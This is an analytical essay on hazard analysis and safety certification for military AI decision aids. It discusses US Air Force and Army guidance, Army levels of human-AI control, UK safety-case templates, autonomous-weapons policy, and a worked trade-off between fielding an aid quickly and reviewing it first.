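Lewis recommends regular experiments with detailed measurements, and a named person or office responsible for AI safety. He supports this with an example from chess, in which amateurs with ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and the strongest programs. The analogy is weak for air defence, where crews may not see every aircraft and an enemy can disguise the ones they do see. The recommendation to experiment is still sound, because experiments would show whether a particular crew and aid do better together. The plan contains no fault tree or hazard log for any system.

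*Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an official U.S. Air Force advisory for offices that buy or modify aircraft, addresses a narrower question. It warns that designs using machine learning typically do not meet all of the service's verification criteria for safety-critical software, because the usual tests and analyses may be insufficient. This warning agrees with the Navy research on code analysis. Programmes may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and the service recommends that they consult its airworthiness experts early.

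Tailoring could mean either adding a conventional safeguard that reviewers can verify or dropping a criterion that the model fails. The advisory leaves those decisions to each programme and its experts, so its value depends on how firmly they insist on the safeguard.

### The Army's levels, from augmentation to decisions nobody can override

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has to certify that equipment is safe before soldiers receive it. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a set of slides, describes how the command's safety office proposes to do this for AI. The slides name six levels but do not define them in detail, so the warship examples are one interpretation.

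| Level | Name | Possible example on the warship |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The aid cleans up the radar picture |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance in decision-making | The aid labels an aircraft and recommends a response |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The aid points the sensors while the operator identifies aircraft |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | The aid leads in working out a response, and the operator adjusts it |
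| 3A | AI decisions or actions that a person can override | The ship fires unless the operator stops it |
| 3B | AI decisions or actions that nobody can override | The ship fires and the operator cannot stop it |

Mutuel expected requests to certify systems from level 1 up to 3A, but not 3B.

The levels describe who does what, which is useful for drawing a control diagram, but they are a poor measure of danger. An operator with ten minutes and a second radar could safely supervise some level 3A systems, while the warship's operator, at level 1B, has 40 seconds and may have no other source of data. MIL-STD-882E's control categories at least account for time and independent safeguards.

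The method's more important change is to assess "composite risk", which combines the risk in the equipment with the risk in the operation. The Army has usually assessed the two separately. An engineer might rate the classifier acceptable because it is rarely wrong, and a commander might rate a patrol acceptable because the crew has a good decision aid. Neither would have considered how the classifier would perform on a patrol beside an air route whose traffic differs from its training data. Mutuel also wants the commands that receive an AI system to monitor it and report back.

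The safety office uses STPA to supplement the older analyses. Its list of stakeholders for a family of future Army aircraft includes commanders, aircrew, maintainers, soldiers on the ground, pilot instructors and noncombatants. Because noncombatants are on the list, harm to them counts as a loss from the first step of the analysis.

Mutuel reports that the analysis found missing interfaces and produced test cases that several disciplines could use. The case is closer to real acquisition than an invented example, but Mutuel does not say in the slides how many interfaces were missing, whether designers added them, or what an older method would have found. The Army cancelled the scout aircraft in the example in February 2024, so the results can never be checked against the experience of its crews.

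Mutuel also acknowledges that STPA is not a complete solution, that the Army is losing experienced staff, and that a good result depends heavily on choosing the right team. At the time of the slides, the command had begun revising its software safety regulation to cover AI. The method is best described as a proposal with some early use.

### Safety cases in the United Kingdom

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory. Their template for hazard analysis has six claims:

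1. The criteria for judging risk are adequate.
2. The method of analysis is appropriate.
3. The analysts are suitably qualified and experienced.
4. The analysis identifies all relevant hazardous scenarios.
5. It identifies all credible causes.
6. It identifies all potential controls.

The team must support each claim with evidence and then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose the warship's team claims to have identified all credible causes of a false "hostile" label. Its evidence is a fault tree and the results of 5,000 simulated encounters. A reviewer points out that the simulator does not include damaged aircraft. The team can add them, or narrow the claim and restrict where the ship may use the aid. If it does neither, the doubt stays in the safety case, where the person who accepts the risk can see it.

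Bloomfield and colleagues list several defeaters that would be a problem for any AI programme. Qualified people may be hard to find, simulators may be unreliable, and nobody may be able to estimate how often the model will fail. They suggest handling the last problem by assuming the worst case or starting with a limited deployment. For a weapon, assuming the worst case would often be better, because a limited deployment still exposes people to the hazard.

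British programmes also have to show that they have reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. The team has to list the possible controls and justify leaving any of them out by weighing the benefit against the cost and technical effort. If the ship could compare its targets with allied flight plans at little expense, the team could not justify omitting the check just because the risk score was low. MIL-STD-882E has a similar aim, but a US programme can more easily present a list of completed tasks as if it were proof of safety, whereas a British team has to explain in its safety case why those tasks were enough.

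That advantage depends on honest criticism. Much of the evidence the template suggests, such as minutes of review meetings, shows that people discussed hazards but not that they found them. A team that wants approval may raise only the doubts it can answer, so someone outside the team should look for defeaters.

The template does not transfer directly to the warship, because Bloomfield and colleagues wrote it for autonomous systems with no direct operator and excluded any with an autonomous war-fighting capability. A team using it for a decision aid would have to add claims about the operator's time, information and authority to refuse.

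### Policy on autonomous weapons, and the gap beside it

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on AI in weapons, covers autonomy. Lewis explains that the department wrote it before it had autonomous weapons, to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, and that it requires senior officials to review autonomous systems. A decision aid whose operator approves every shot would seem not to need this review, although it may use the same classifier as an autonomous weapon.

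According to Lewis, the Aegis system on Navy ships has one mode in which it can engage targets without human intervention and others in which it acts as a decision aid, recommending an engagement and waiting for approval. A hazard analysis would have to cover all of these modes.

Aids that only advise fall under the department's general ethical principles for AI and its strategy for carrying them out, which include accountability and human control. But Lugo and Davis found in 2026 that the software pathway had no standard document or review in which a programme must show that its operators can actually supervise the aid. MIL-STD-882E also lacks specific guidance on AI, so much still depends on whether an individual office chooses to ask for that evidence.

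### What is public about aids in service?

The published work on military decision aids differs greatly in kind:

| Work | Kind of document | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Advice | Types of AI application |
| Cruz and colleagues | Student research | Hypothetical air and missile defence aids |
| Nagy and Sivapragasam | Navy-funded research | An invented mission planner and robots |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Template | Autonomous systems in general |
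| U.S. Air Force | Official advisory | Safety-critical AI on aircraft in general |
| Green | An engineer's overview | A fictional office-cleaning robot |
| Mutuel | Proposed certification method | Future Army aircraft, in outline |
| Lugo and Davis | Policy study | An invented targeting aid |

None of these is a completed hazard analysis of a decision aid in service. Green describes something close to a real system, a ground surveillance system whose software uses machine learning to detect and track people and vehicles. But the slides use the cleaning robot as their example for failure modes and design mitigations.

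Lugo and Davis based part of their hypothetical decision aid on Project Maven, the Pentagon effort to analyse intelligence with computer vision. They took its general purpose from public descriptions and did not examine its safety records. Their ratings therefore do not show how well anyone has analysed the hazards of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of the project.

An analysis can exist without being public, because under the joint manual a programme sends its safety data to the boards, and the boards send their findings to the programme manager. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, a hazard log that recorded which flight paths cause errors in the warship's classifier would be very useful to an enemy.

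Secrecy prevents outside engineers from checking the reasoning, and other programmes may repeat the same mistakes. A navy could publish less sensitive facts, such as which methods it used, who reviewed the results and whether crews took part in tests with planted errors. These facts would show whether anyone had done the analysis and tests, though they would not prove that an aid is safe.

### Speed or rigor?

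Safety is one argument for fielding aids quickly. Crews without an aid also make fatal mistakes, so a delay can lead to deaths that the aid would have prevented. Lewis adds that militaries have often been slow to adopt new technology and have risked losing their advantage to enemies who adopted it faster. Users may also find faults that no reviewer imagined, and a programme that releases software often can correct them sooner.

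The case for rigor depends on faults that users are unlikely to notice in time. Suppose identification errors kill four people a year across a fleet with no aid. A sound aid would cut that to two, but an aid with a serious hidden fault would raise it to ten. A six-month review would find the fault. If the aid is sound, waiting for the review means one more death than fielding it at once. If it is faulty and the navy fields it at once, three more people die in the six months before someone discovers the fault. With these invented figures, immediate fielding saves lives on average only if the chance of a serious fault is below 25%.

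If the fault affects only damaged allies, which ships rarely meet, it might take two years to discover. At the same death rate, the faulty aid would then cause 12 extra deaths, and fielding the aid immediately would make sense only if the chance of a fault were below about 8%. Fielding an aid quickly is easier to justify when the likely errors show up every day, such as a cluttered display, than when they are rare and fatal.

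Lewis argues that safety and effectiveness need not conflict. In Afghanistan, US special operations forces re-examined how they chose targets because of concern about civilian casualties. Their rate of civilian casualties fell and they had more successful missions, since the same weaknesses had been causing both the casualties and the failed missions. The plan gives no figures, and the forces were improving a process they already used, so the example doesn't show that reviewing new software adds no delay. It does suggest that having fewer failed operations later makes up for some of the time spent on review.

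Programmes can also shorten the wait without dropping the analysis. The joint manual gives weapons for urgent operational needs priority in review. A navy could first field the warship's aid as a display that only sorts tracks, while analysts finish assessing its engagement recommendations. Crews would get some of the benefit early, and developers would get recordings from real patrols before anyone had to decide whether to fire on the aid's advice.
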